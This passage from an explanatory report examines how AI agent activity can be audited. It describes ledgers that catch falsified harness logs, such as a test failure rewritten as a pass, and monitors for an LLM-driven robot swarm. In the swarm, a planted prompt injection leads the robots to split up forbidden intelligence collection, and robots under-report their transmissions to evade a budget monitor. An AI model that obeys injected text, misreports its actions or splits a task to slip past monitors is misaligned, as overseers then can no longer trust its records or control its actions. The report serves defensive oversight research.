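An auditor has to judge an unfamiliar log using rules written before it arrived. Dai and colleagues tested this on logs from three further sets of runs, reading one log at a time. The last column counts untouched logs that the program wrongly flagged for invented or rewritten text.

| Logs | Alterations found | Untouched logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with later ones |
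| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the false alarms in the DeepSeek runs came from runs that ended with a tool call. The output of that last call never goes back to the model, so the relay has no copy of it. The researchers had already exempted this case in one log format. After reading the new logs, they extended the exemption to two other formats and made some smaller changes. False alarms fell from about one log in three to one in 115. But an exemption written to fit a set of logs is bound to do well on those logs, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how the method would do on others.

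The GPT-5.5 runs are a better test of that question because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption in November 2026, before the first run. The program found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions in the first three harnesses, with no false alarms. It also correctly reported omissions in 15 untouched SWE-agent logs, which were missing tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 untouched logs with the ledger of the wrong run, and the program flagged all of them.

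None of the 140 logs from all five harnesses produced a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate for similar runs is probably below 3%. But the tasks were all programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and longer or more varied work could produce kinds of text that the exemptions don't cover. In a separate adversarial test, the researchers found one gap in the rules and fixed it.

The environment boundary was useful when a harness gave false results to both the model and the log. The researchers modified the harness so that whenever a certain test failed, it replaced the output with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The model received the false result through the relay, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic matched the log. But the test program had ended with an exit code that meant failure. Checking the exit codes detected the substitution in all 11 runs where it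 occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

### What the ledger misses

The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the whole system, could rewrite the ledger to match a false log. The only protection is a copy that the operator can't change. Model providers, the companies that sell access to models, often store such copies of the calls they receive. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with the first three harnesses, and every one was identical to the ledger's copy. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls.

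These copies also cover only the model boundary, so an operator could still falsify the record of which programs ran and which files changed. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has no outside provider to keep a copy. In that case the ledger can still expose a harness that misreports, but an outsider has to trust the operator.

A second writer also can't record events that cross neither boundary. If a person clicks "approve" in the harness's own window, the click may neither pass through the model nor start a program. The harness's log would then be the only record of that consent. The three consumer products in the study ran with every confirmation answered in advance, so the results don't show how often harnesses fail to record such approvals or invent them. This matters for controls like the one in Anthropic's system card, where a model supplied a quotation that its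 user had never written.

Some events cross a boundary but leave only a partial trace. In the GPT-5.5 runs with the first three harnesses, the program missed only one rewritten entry, a final tool output in which "FAILED" had become "PASSED". The output never went back to the model. The ledger had the program's exit code, which could have contradicted "PASSED", but it had no copy of the output.

### Two other designs and what they cost

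Two other designs from 2026 focus more on what a record should contain and how to protect it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from what an auditor needs to know: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, they say the verdict must be "undecidable". For example, a log of a million payments with no field for approvals can't show whether a person approved each one. The auditor should then abstain or answer "unknown".

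Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale measures only integrity. The false aider logs had a valid hash chain, so they would qualify for the third level, and a signature from aider would have raised them to the highest. Nian and colleagues propose a separate measure of completeness, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, but calculating it requires knowing how many actions took place, which the record can't establish. They acknowledge a similar problem with stages of a run, such as retries and approvals, because a stage that never happened looks the same as one that nobody recorded.

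The researchers describe Aegis, a gateway that intercepts each tool call before it runs, to show that good records are practical to keep. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. A gateway like this could serve as a second writer for tool calls if the harness could not bypass it, but the tests did not check whether a dishonest harness could do so. The evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

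*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on disputes between organisations. If one company's agent gives a task to another's and something goes wrong, neither company will want to rely on the other's log. The recorder stores what the agent proposed, what it did, who approved it and who delegated it, among other details. It links these events in a hash chain and combines every hundred into a tree like the one described above. It then combines the tree's top hash with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain. The blockchain acts as the other party that holds the checkpoint, so the companies don't have to agree on a trusted third party in advance. If they already have a trusted third party, the researchers say an ordinary timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

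They tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding the trees exposed those too. Only the published hashes exposed equivocation, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different party, because each version is consistent on its own. However, the simulated forger did not recompute all the later hashes and trees after an edit. Someone with full control of the computer could do so, and then only the published hashes or a copy kept elsewhere would reveal the edit.

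| Design | What it can expose | What it can miss | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway described by Nian and colleagues | Forbidden tool calls; later changes to its record | Tool calls that bypass it | 8.3 milliseconds per tool call |
| Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Edits, deletions, reordering and rival versions | Events that never reach it | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 to publish hashes for 100,000 events |
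| Ledger by Dai and colleagues | Omissions, inventions and rewritten entries in the harness's log | Events that cross neither boundary; changes by the operator where no outside copy exists | About 1 millisecond per model call; storage of 1.08 to 2.78 times the size of the log |

The delays in the table are medians and measure different things. The gateway's 8.3 milliseconds include checking each call against a policy, while the recorder's 48 microseconds cover little more than writing an event down. Plain logging took 20 microseconds in the same test. None of these delays would be noticeable next to a language model that takes a second or more to reply. The $2.30 assumes a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and publishing the same hashes on Ethereum itself would have cost $6,885. Publishing less often is cheaper but gives an attacker longer to rewrite recent events. At one event per second,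 batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events unprotected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses it before it enters a batch, the published hashes will still match. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but they haven't built this.

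The recorder and the ledger could work together. Publishing the ledger's hashes as they are created would stop an operator from rewriting it months later, when a dispute begins. It would not stop an operator from falsifying the ledger during the run, before the hashes are published. Detecting that requires a record kept by someone the operator does not control, such as the model provider, but the provider sees only what the model receives and returns.

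## Missing reports in a robot swarm

Even an honest and complete record is useless to a monitor that never receives it. Radio links fail, and someone who wants to hide a violation can jam them. A monitor that receives no report has to work out whether nothing happened or a report went missing. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study what a monitor can conclude when reports may be missing. They assume that observers never lie, and that an adversary can delay or suppress their messages but can't alter them. Their test case is a simulated swarm of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) robots, which Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026).

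### Four robots and three rules

The swarm has three drones and a ground vehicle. On each robot, a language model turns the mission order into commands, such as surveying a sector with a camera, and conventional software does the flying and driving. Under the order, the robots must watch two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone, and not build a complete intelligence profile of a site called Facility X without approval.

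During the mission, one drone retrieves a note that an adversary has planted. The note contains instructions for the robots to split up the work of collecting information on Facility X. It is a prompt injection, meaning text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. One drone records the site's coordinates, another photographs it, the third identifies its communications equipment, and the ground vehicle maps the access routes.

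The monitor checks three rules, each over a sliding window of time that ends at the present:

- Collective package: the robots break this rule if, between them, they collect all four kinds of information on Facility X within the window and nobody has authorised it.
- Emission budget: the bytes transmitted by all the robots in the window must not add up to more than a budget *B*. The limit makes the swarm harder to detect by its radio signals.
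- Authorised entry: a robot may enter a sensitive zone only if someone authorised it to do so within the window.

The attack breaks all three, although no robot transmits more than 300 bytes or uses a forbidden sensor. A monitor that observes only one robot detects no violation. A central monitor has to combine reports from the whole swarm to detect the violations, so it depends on those reports arriving.

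### Two histories with the same evidence

Ideally, this monitor would be sound (it never issues a false clear or a false alarm), decisive (it always answers "violation" or "no violation") and available (it always answers by a deadline). Kekatos and colleagues prove that no monitor can have all three properties if an adversary can suppress reports. The proof constructs two histories that the monitor can't tell apart. For the package rule, the proof goes as follows.

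1. In history A, all four robots collect their part of the package without authorisation, which breaks the rule. The adversary jams the third drone's report, so the monitor receives only the other three.
2. In history B, the third drone collects nothing, and the other robots do exactly what they did in history A. Three parts don't make a package, so the swarm has kept the rule. The monitor receives the same three reports.
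3. When the deadline arrives, the monitor has heard nothing from the third drone in either history. Messages can take any length of time, so the silence doesn't reveal whether a report is on its way, lost, or was never sent.
4. An available monitor must answer now, and a decisive one must choose between "violation" and "no violation". Since its evidence is the same in both histories, its answer is too.
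5. If it answers "no violation", it has issued a false clear in history A. If it answers "violation", it has raised a false alarm in history B. In either case it isn't sound.

The same construction works for any rule whose violation can be proved by a finite set of reports from at least two robots. It takes a smallest set that proves a violation and suppresses one report from it. Treating every missing report as a violation doesn't solve the problem, because the monitor would then be wrong in history B.

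The proof depends on several assumptions, and the result does not apply to a system that breaks any of them. If one robot's own records can settle a question, a monitor on that robot can answer it without waiting for a message. If every message is certain to arrive within, say, two seconds, three seconds of silence from a robot shows that it sent nothing. A monitor without a deadline can wait for the missing report, but this helps only if the report eventually arrives.

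Where the assumptions hold, the monitor cannot have all three properties. Giving up soundness would defeat its purpose, and giving up the deadline may leave a commander without an answer during the mission. The remaining option is to allow a third verdict, "unknown", which would not be wrong in either history. Kekatos and colleagues compare this with the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several computers. When a network failure separates the computers, such a database must sometimes either refuse to answer or risk giving an inconsistent answer, much as the swarm's monitor must either abstain or risk a wrong verdict.

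A monitor that always returned "unknown" would be sound and available but useless. The researchers therefore also require it to reach the correct definite verdict within a limited time whenever no report is missing. For the package rule, the four collection reports are enough for a verdict of "violation", because honest robots don't invent events. For a verdict of "no violation", the monitor must also rule out any missing report that would change the answer.

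### Finding out what is missing

The protocol proposed by Kekatos and colleagues uses four mechanisms to handle missing reports. Each robot numbers its events in order, so if event 5 arrives without event 4, the monitor can detect that event 4 is missing. Each robot also periodically sends a short summary containing the time and its highest event number so far. Without the summary, the monitor could not detect the loss of a robot's latest event until a later one arrived. The monitor uses its own clock to mark a robot as silent if no summary arrives for too long. Finally, the monitor dates each verdict to the latest time for which it has a complete account from every robot.

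In the invented example below, each robot sends a summary every 10 seconds, and the monitor marks a robot as silent after 15 seconds without one. By 0:10, the monitor has already received the coordinates and the access routes. The camera drone takes the photographs, and the radio drone identifies the communications equipment.

| Time | What reaches the monitor | Verdict on the package rule |
|---|---|---|
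| 0:10 | Summaries from all four robots, with no events missing | No violation up to 0:10 |
| 0:20 | Summaries from all four; the camera drone's highest number is 3, but the monitor has only its events 1 and 2 | Unknown after 0:10 |
| 0:23 | The camera drone's event 3, sent again: it photographed the site at 0:14 | No violation up to 0:20 |
| 0:30 | Summaries from every robot except the radio drone | No violation up to 0:20 |
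| 0:35 | Still nothing from the radio drone, which the monitor marks as silent | Unknown after 0:20 |
| 0:50 | The radio drone reconnects and sends its stored events: it identified the equipment at 0:26 | Violation |

The time stated in the verdict matters most at 0:30, when the swarm has already completed the package but the monitor hasn't yet detected anything wrong with the radio drone. Declaring "no violation as of 0:30" would be a false clear. "No violation up to 0:20" is true, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a statement about the present.

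The clock has to be outside the robots' control. If the monitor measured time by the messages it received, jamming every robot would stop the clock, and the timeout would never expire.

Timeouts are also the least reliable of these mechanisms, because silence may only mean that the link is slow, whereas a gap in the numbers proves that an event is missing. Kekatos and colleagues tried several timeouts in 300 simulated missions with irregular delays. A two-second timeout wrongly marked a robot as silent about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second timeout reduced this to about 0.5 times, and a ten-second timeout eliminated these errors, but the monitor then took about nine seconds to detect real jamming. These errors do limited harm, since they lead to an unnecessary "unknown" instead of a false verdict.

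### Why departures must be reported

So far, we have assumed that the monitor has an accurate list of the robots in the swarm. In practice, robots join, leave and get destroyed, and this matters for rules about the whole group. Suppose the swarm must observe four sectors, with one robot responsible for each. In one history, a robot leaves the swarm and nobody takes over its sector, so the swarm breaks the rule. In another, the robot stays and observes its sector, but an adversary jams it before it can report. The monitor receives nothing from the robot in either history. Even a perfect test of which robots the monitor can currently reach would not distinguish the two histories, because it can't reach this robot in either.

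Kekatos and colleagues therefore require a departing robot to report that it is leaving in a numbered message, as it would any other event. If the report arrives, it shows that the sector went unobserved. If it doesn't, the monitor treats the silence as missing evidence.

The test consisted of six simulated missions. A robot left in three of them, and an adversary silenced a robot in the other three. A monitor that treated silence as departure, and dropped the robot's sector from the requirement, issued 24 false clears. One that counted every silent robot as a member issued none, but it returned "unknown" 27 times when the departure had already settled the question. A monitor that received reports of departures made neither error and still returned "unknown" when the adversary had silenced the robot.

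The monitor can also wrongly report a violation if a drone has permission to enter the zone but the message granting it is lost. Kekatos and colleagues classify the entry and package rules as ones where later messages can never overturn a violation, but a late authorisation would overturn one. To be sound, the monitor would also need a complete account from whoever grants permission. The main fault tests suppressed a report of a photograph and jammed a drone, but never withheld an authorisation.

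### How the monitors performed

The main experiment ran the attack once with all messages delivered, once without the report of the photograph, and once with the third drone jammed. The robots broke all three rules in each run, for a total of nine incidents. The researchers compared separate monitors on each robot, an ordinary central monitor that treats whatever it receives as the full record, and the new protocol.

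| Monitor | All messages delivered | Photograph report lost | Third drone jammed | False clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 detected | 9 |
| Ordinary central monitor | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
| Protocol | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

Without the photograph report, the package looked incomplete. Jamming the third drone hid another part of the package and removed that drone's transmissions from the total, so the total appeared to be within budget. The protocol and the ordinary central monitor both detected six of the nine violations. For the other three, the protocol returned "unknown", while the central monitor cleared them.

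The nine false clears in the first row follow from the design of the comparison, because a monitor on one robot can't express a rule about the whole swarm and the researchers counted the lack of a verdict as a clear. The other rows also come from a scripted simulation with four robots, so they show that the mechanisms work as intended but not how often they would succeed in the field. The researchers repeated the comparison on 500 missions with random timing and membership. When a random report went missing, the ordinary monitor always cleared the violation and the protocol never did.

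The protocol needed both gap detection and the clock. Without gap detection, it issued one false clear when the photograph report was lost. Without the clock, it issued two false clears when the third drone was jammed.

Another experiment tested only the package rule and varied what the robots sent in each reporting window. A summary takes 24 bytes and an event report takes 96 bytes, and each robot produced four events per window. The last two columns count the moments when the monitor had to answer.

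| Sent by each robot | Bytes per window | False clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Only the summary | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All events but no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Dropping the summary reduces traffic by less than 7% and causes 25 false clears. Some occur because the missing photograph report was the last event its drone sent, so no later event could expose the gap. The jammed drone caused the rest, because a monitor that expects no summaries can't detect when they stop. Dropping events instead of the summary prevents the monitor from detecting the violation, but it still detects that evidence is missing and never clears the swarm. The summary stays the same size however many events a robot reports,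 and at 16 events per window it accounts for less than 2% of the traffic.

### When a coordinator is destroyed

The robots report their events to a nearby coordinator, which forwards the reports to the monitor. The coordinator is also a machine in the field, so an adversary could destroy it along with any reports it hasn't yet forwarded.

Whether the monitor can detect the loss depends on who numbers the events. Suppose the coordinator numbers them, forwards events 1 to 5, and is destroyed while holding 6 to 8. Its replacement starts a new sequence at 1. The monitor receives two unbroken sequences, with no sign that three events are missing. Similarly, if a harness numbers its own log entries, an action it never logged leaves no gap. If the robots number their own events instead, a gap appears when one of them next reports through the replacement, but until then the monitor can issue a false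 clear.

Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a coordinator at six points in the simulated mission. In the runs below, each robot deleted events once the coordinator had acknowledged them. A tick is one of the regular moments when the monitor must give a verdict.

| Who numbers the events | Date of the verdict | Runs with a false clear | How long the loss stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Present moment | 6 of 6 | 22 ticks, the rest of the mission |
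| Robots | Present moment | 6 of 6 | 7 ticks |
| Robots | Last moment fully covered | 0 of 6 | Never hidden |

The researchers had thought that numbering by the robots would be enough, but this experiment showed that it wasn't. Only dating the verdict to the last fully covered moment prevented every false clear, but it made the verdicts 4.3 ticks out of date on average. The researchers then repeated the test with real messaging software and killed the coordinator's process. The protocol again issued no false clears, while the versions that dated verdicts to the present issued them in four to six of the six runs.

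Avoiding a false clear doesn't recover the lost evidence. In every run in the table, the final verdict stayed unresolved because the robots had deleted their copies of the events. When the robots kept each event until the monitor itself had acknowledged it, they could resend the lost events through the replacement, and the monitor reached a definite verdict in every run.

### An earlier approach to incomplete logs

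Monitors with a third verdict existed before this work. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2012), in *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs*, pointed out that most monitors treated an unrecorded event as one that had not happened. Modgil and colleagues' contract monitor does the same. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, found that most methods still assumed a complete and error-free record.

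Basin and colleagues mark each event as true, false or unknown, and work out whether the unknown ones could affect the verdict. In one example, a web server must not serve a request that a firewall has recently denied. Suppose the server's log fails for a moment. If the firewall denied some requests shortly before, the server may have served one of them, so the verdict is "unknown". If the firewall denied none, the server can't have broken the rule at that moment, so the monitor can clear the server despite the missing entries.

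The swarm protocol abstains more readily than the method Basin and colleagues propose. At 0:20 in the example above, the monitor had two of the four parts and had detected that one event was missing. Even if that event supplied a third part, the package would still have been incomplete. A monitor using their method could have declared "no violation up to 0:20" without waiting for the event. Combining the two methods might avoid some of the abstentions.

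The 2012 method also handles logs that contradict each other. Suppose a contract requires a company to pay for each document within five days of receiving it. If one party's log alone settled whether a delivery took place, that party could cheat, as in the purchase described earlier. Basin and colleagues treat the claim that a delivery took place as true if both logs record it, false if neither does, and unknown if they disagree. When the logs disagree, the verdict is "no violation" if the company has paid anyway and "unknown" if it hasn't, so neither party can settle the question in its own favour by falsifying its log.

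They also require that a definite verdict remain correct when someone later fills the gaps, so that nobody can make a violation look like compliance by withholding part of a log. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) extended this approach to messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all. Its monitor starts with the entire timeline unknown, fills it in as messages arrive, and gives a verdict as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

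The 2012 method assumes that the monitor already knows where the gaps are. It treats a logging program as recording everything until it crashes and nothing until it restarts, with the monitor getting the crash times from another source. This assumption is reasonable for a server that fails by accident, but it doesn't hold when an adversary suppresses one chosen message and lets the rest through. The swarm's numbers, summaries and timeouts are designed to reveal the gap in that case.

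### The cost of abstaining and the robots that under-report

The protocol avoids false clears by abstaining more often. Even when the robots sent everything, the monitor returned "unknown" at 26 of the 69 moments in the reporting experiment, which included two runs with missing evidence. An adversary who keeps jamming one robot can hold the verdict at "unknown" indefinitely, while the last definite verdict becomes increasingly out of date. An "unknown" still gives a commander a reason to pause the mission or send another robot, which a false clear would not. But if the commander halts the mission at every "unknown", the adversary can stop it with a jammer alone.

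The method also depends on the robots reporting honestly. The planted note misleads the language model that plans the robot's actions, but the researchers assume that separate software, which the model can't influence, records those actions. This assumption would not hold for many of the agents described earlier, because they wrote their own reports. A robot can leave a transmission out of its record, or understate its size, and still number its events without a gap and send every summary on time.

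Kekatos and colleagues tried one case of this kind. The robots transmitted 1,200 bytes but reported only 800, below the 900-byte budget. A monitor relying on their reports found no violation. An independent radio receiver, acting as a second writer, measured 1,200 bytes, which exposed the violation and identified the robots that had under-reported. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the monitor returned "unknown". The test assumed that the receiver was honest. A radio receiver can also confirm only what the robots transmit, so it could not have shown whether a drone had taken a photograph and left it out of its report.

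## The Byzantine generals and panels of AI validators

The test that exposed the under-reporting robots relied on one honest radio receiver. If any observer might lie, a monitor can ask several and compare their answers. The number of liars this method can tolerate depends on whether one monitor or several must reach the verdict, whether the observers sign their reports, and how often honest observers make the same mistake.

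### Three generals and one traitor

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport published the basic limits in 1980, after working on a NASA-funded project to build computers that keep running when parts of them fail. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to attack or retreat to several lieutenants, who can communicate only by messenger. Some of these generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution must meet two requirements:

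- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In a real system, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the computers that read it. A component has a Byzantine fault if it can behave in any way, including equivocating (giving different values to different computers).

With three generals, one traitor is enough to make the problem unsolvable if messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

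- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 can't tell these two cases apart and so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" must retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. The proof about the robot swarm used the same method.

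A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three values. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 3 lies about it, the other two each have "attack" twice and "retreat" once, so they attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and exchange the same three values, so they reach the same decision, though the traitor can influence what it is.

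In general, surviving *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Suppose six generals could survive two traitors. Three generals could then use the same method, with each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would still work. But no method works for three generals with one traitor, so none works for six with two. Seven generals are enough to survive two traitors, but the relaying procedure then takes 156 messages, compared with 9 for four generals and one traitor.

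Signatures make the problem much easier, because a traitor can no longer misquote a loyal general. Lieutenant 2 can claim that the commander said "retreat" only by producing an order with the commander's signature. If the commander signed two different orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they compare them, and both can follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and a larger group can tolerate any number. However, the lieutenants must know when they have received every message, an assurance the swarm's monitor did not have.

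Agreement also doesn't make an input true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value, and their method can ensure only that every computer uses the same value. For an important input, they recommend several devices, such as redundant radars. To establish what happened, a monitor likewise needs several observers of the same event.

### One monitor and a plain fact

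A single monitor has an easier task than the generals, because it doesn't have to agree with anyone else. Suppose *N* observers all witness a plain fact, such as whether an agent deleted a backup, and each can send the monitor a signed report. At most *f* are corrupted and may report anything or stay silent, while the others report the fact correctly. Signatures prevent a corrupted observer from sending reports in another's name.

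The corrupted observers can produce at most *f* matching false reports. If *f* + 1 reports match, at least one comes from an honest observer, so the matching reports are true. To guarantee *f* + 1 true reports, the monitor needs *f* + 1 honest observers in addition to the *f* corrupted ones, or 2*f* + 1 in total. With only 2*f* observers, half could report that the agent deleted the backup and half that it didn't, and the monitor couldn't tell which half was honest.

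Seven observers can therefore include three corrupted ones, and the monitor accepts any answer that four of them give. If the three lie or say nothing, the four honest observers still provide enough matching reports. But if a fourth observer is corrupted, the monitor will accept a lie that all four tell. It couldn't detect this from the reports, so it has to assume the limit on *f* or establish it in another way.

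The argument also assumes that all honest observers give the same answer, which may not be true of a fact that changes. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe three servers, one of them corrupted, that store a value. Suppose the value is an agent's permission to make payments, and its owner revokes it. The corrupted server and one honest server confirm the change, but the other honest server never receives it. When a monitor later asks for the current value, the corrupted server and the outdated one both reply "allowed", and the up-to-date server's reply is delayed. The monitor has *f* + 1 = 2 matching reports, one of them from an honest server, but the answer is wrong.

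The remedy is to return to 3*f* + 1 servers, here four, and to require three of them to confirm each change and each answer. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, at most one of which is corrupted. Every group of three replies therefore includes an honest server that recorded the revocation, so the monitor can't receive three replies of "allowed".

The larger number is also necessary when several monitors must agree on something that honest observers may see differently. Suppose seven observers, three of them corrupted, tell two monitors which of two payment requests arrived first, and the budget covers only one payment. The requests arrive almost together, so two honest observers see request A first and the other two see request B first. The corrupted observers tell one monitor that A was first and the other that B was. Each monitor receives five matching reports, so one approves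 A and the other approves B.

This can't happen if at most two of the seven are corrupted and each monitor requires five matching reports. Each set of five would need at least three honest observers, so two conflicting sets would need six, and there are only five. If the honest observers are divided, neither monitor may receive five matching reports, so practical systems let one member propose an order for the others to confirm. Monitors could also expose the equivocation by comparing signed reports, but if messages can be delayed indefinitely, they may have to act before the comparison is complete.

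### Why a head count can mislead

These limits assume that every observer outside the corrupted group is correct. But honest observers also make mistakes, and a majority vote corrects those mistakes only to the extent that they are independent.

Suppose each of seven observers is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least four of them are, and the probability of this is

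C(7,4) × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ + C(7,5) × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + C(7,6) × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.27%,

where C(7,4) = 35 is the number of ways to choose four observers out of seven. Now add a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a misleading document, leads all seven to the same wrong answer. The majority's error rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 ≈ 5.3%,

about nineteen times as high. More observers would bring this closer to 5% but never below it.

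Testing each observer separately wouldn't reveal the danger. Each would now be wrong 14.5% of the time, and someone who assumed these errors were independent would expect the majority to be wrong only about 1.1% of the time.

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output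 with that of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

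Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They didn't think the specification was to blame. They cautioned that their result came from one problem, and said N-version programming might still be useful. Some of its supporters disputed the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

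*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found the same pattern. It used the original specification with 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Even when two failing programs came from different harnesses, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs). Many programs contained the same geometric error, using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

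Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote of three removes an error only if just one of the programs makes it.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use a panel of language models to judge another model's work, and these judges share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0%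 of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge was right more often than the panel.

A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together, then

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

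Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no panel would be equivalent to more than about 2.6. Some of the shared errors may come from the questions, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But in his simulation, judges who were equally affected by difficulty and otherwise independent still reached about 94% accuracy.

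More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between three Gemini models from Google.

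Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. An 11-model panel that combined leading models with small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to choose the voting rule.

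On exam-style questions, a panel can vote for a wrong answer even when some of its members have the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. But models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote those that were right.

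### When honest validators certify something false

If a panel of models has the power to approve actions, a shared error can cause harm directly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an operator who asks to let a software account change a live system that it could previously only read. Several AI validators examine the same request and evidence. Each identifies itself correctly, replies on time and signs a single verdict. Enough of them approve, but the change breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system separate.

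He and Yu call these validators honest because they follow the voting protocol, even though their judgement is wrong. In the terms used here, they are mistaken observers that make the same mistake. A quorum is the number of approvals needed for a decision. The usual theory of Byzantine faults allows for corrupted validators but assumes that all the others judge correctly. He and Yu's extension, epistemic Byzantine fault tolerance, drops that assumption and uses five quantities:

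- *N* is the number of validators.
- *f* is the largest number that may be corrupted.
- *q* is the number of signatures needed for approval.
- *e* is the largest number of honest validators expected to approve the same false proposal.
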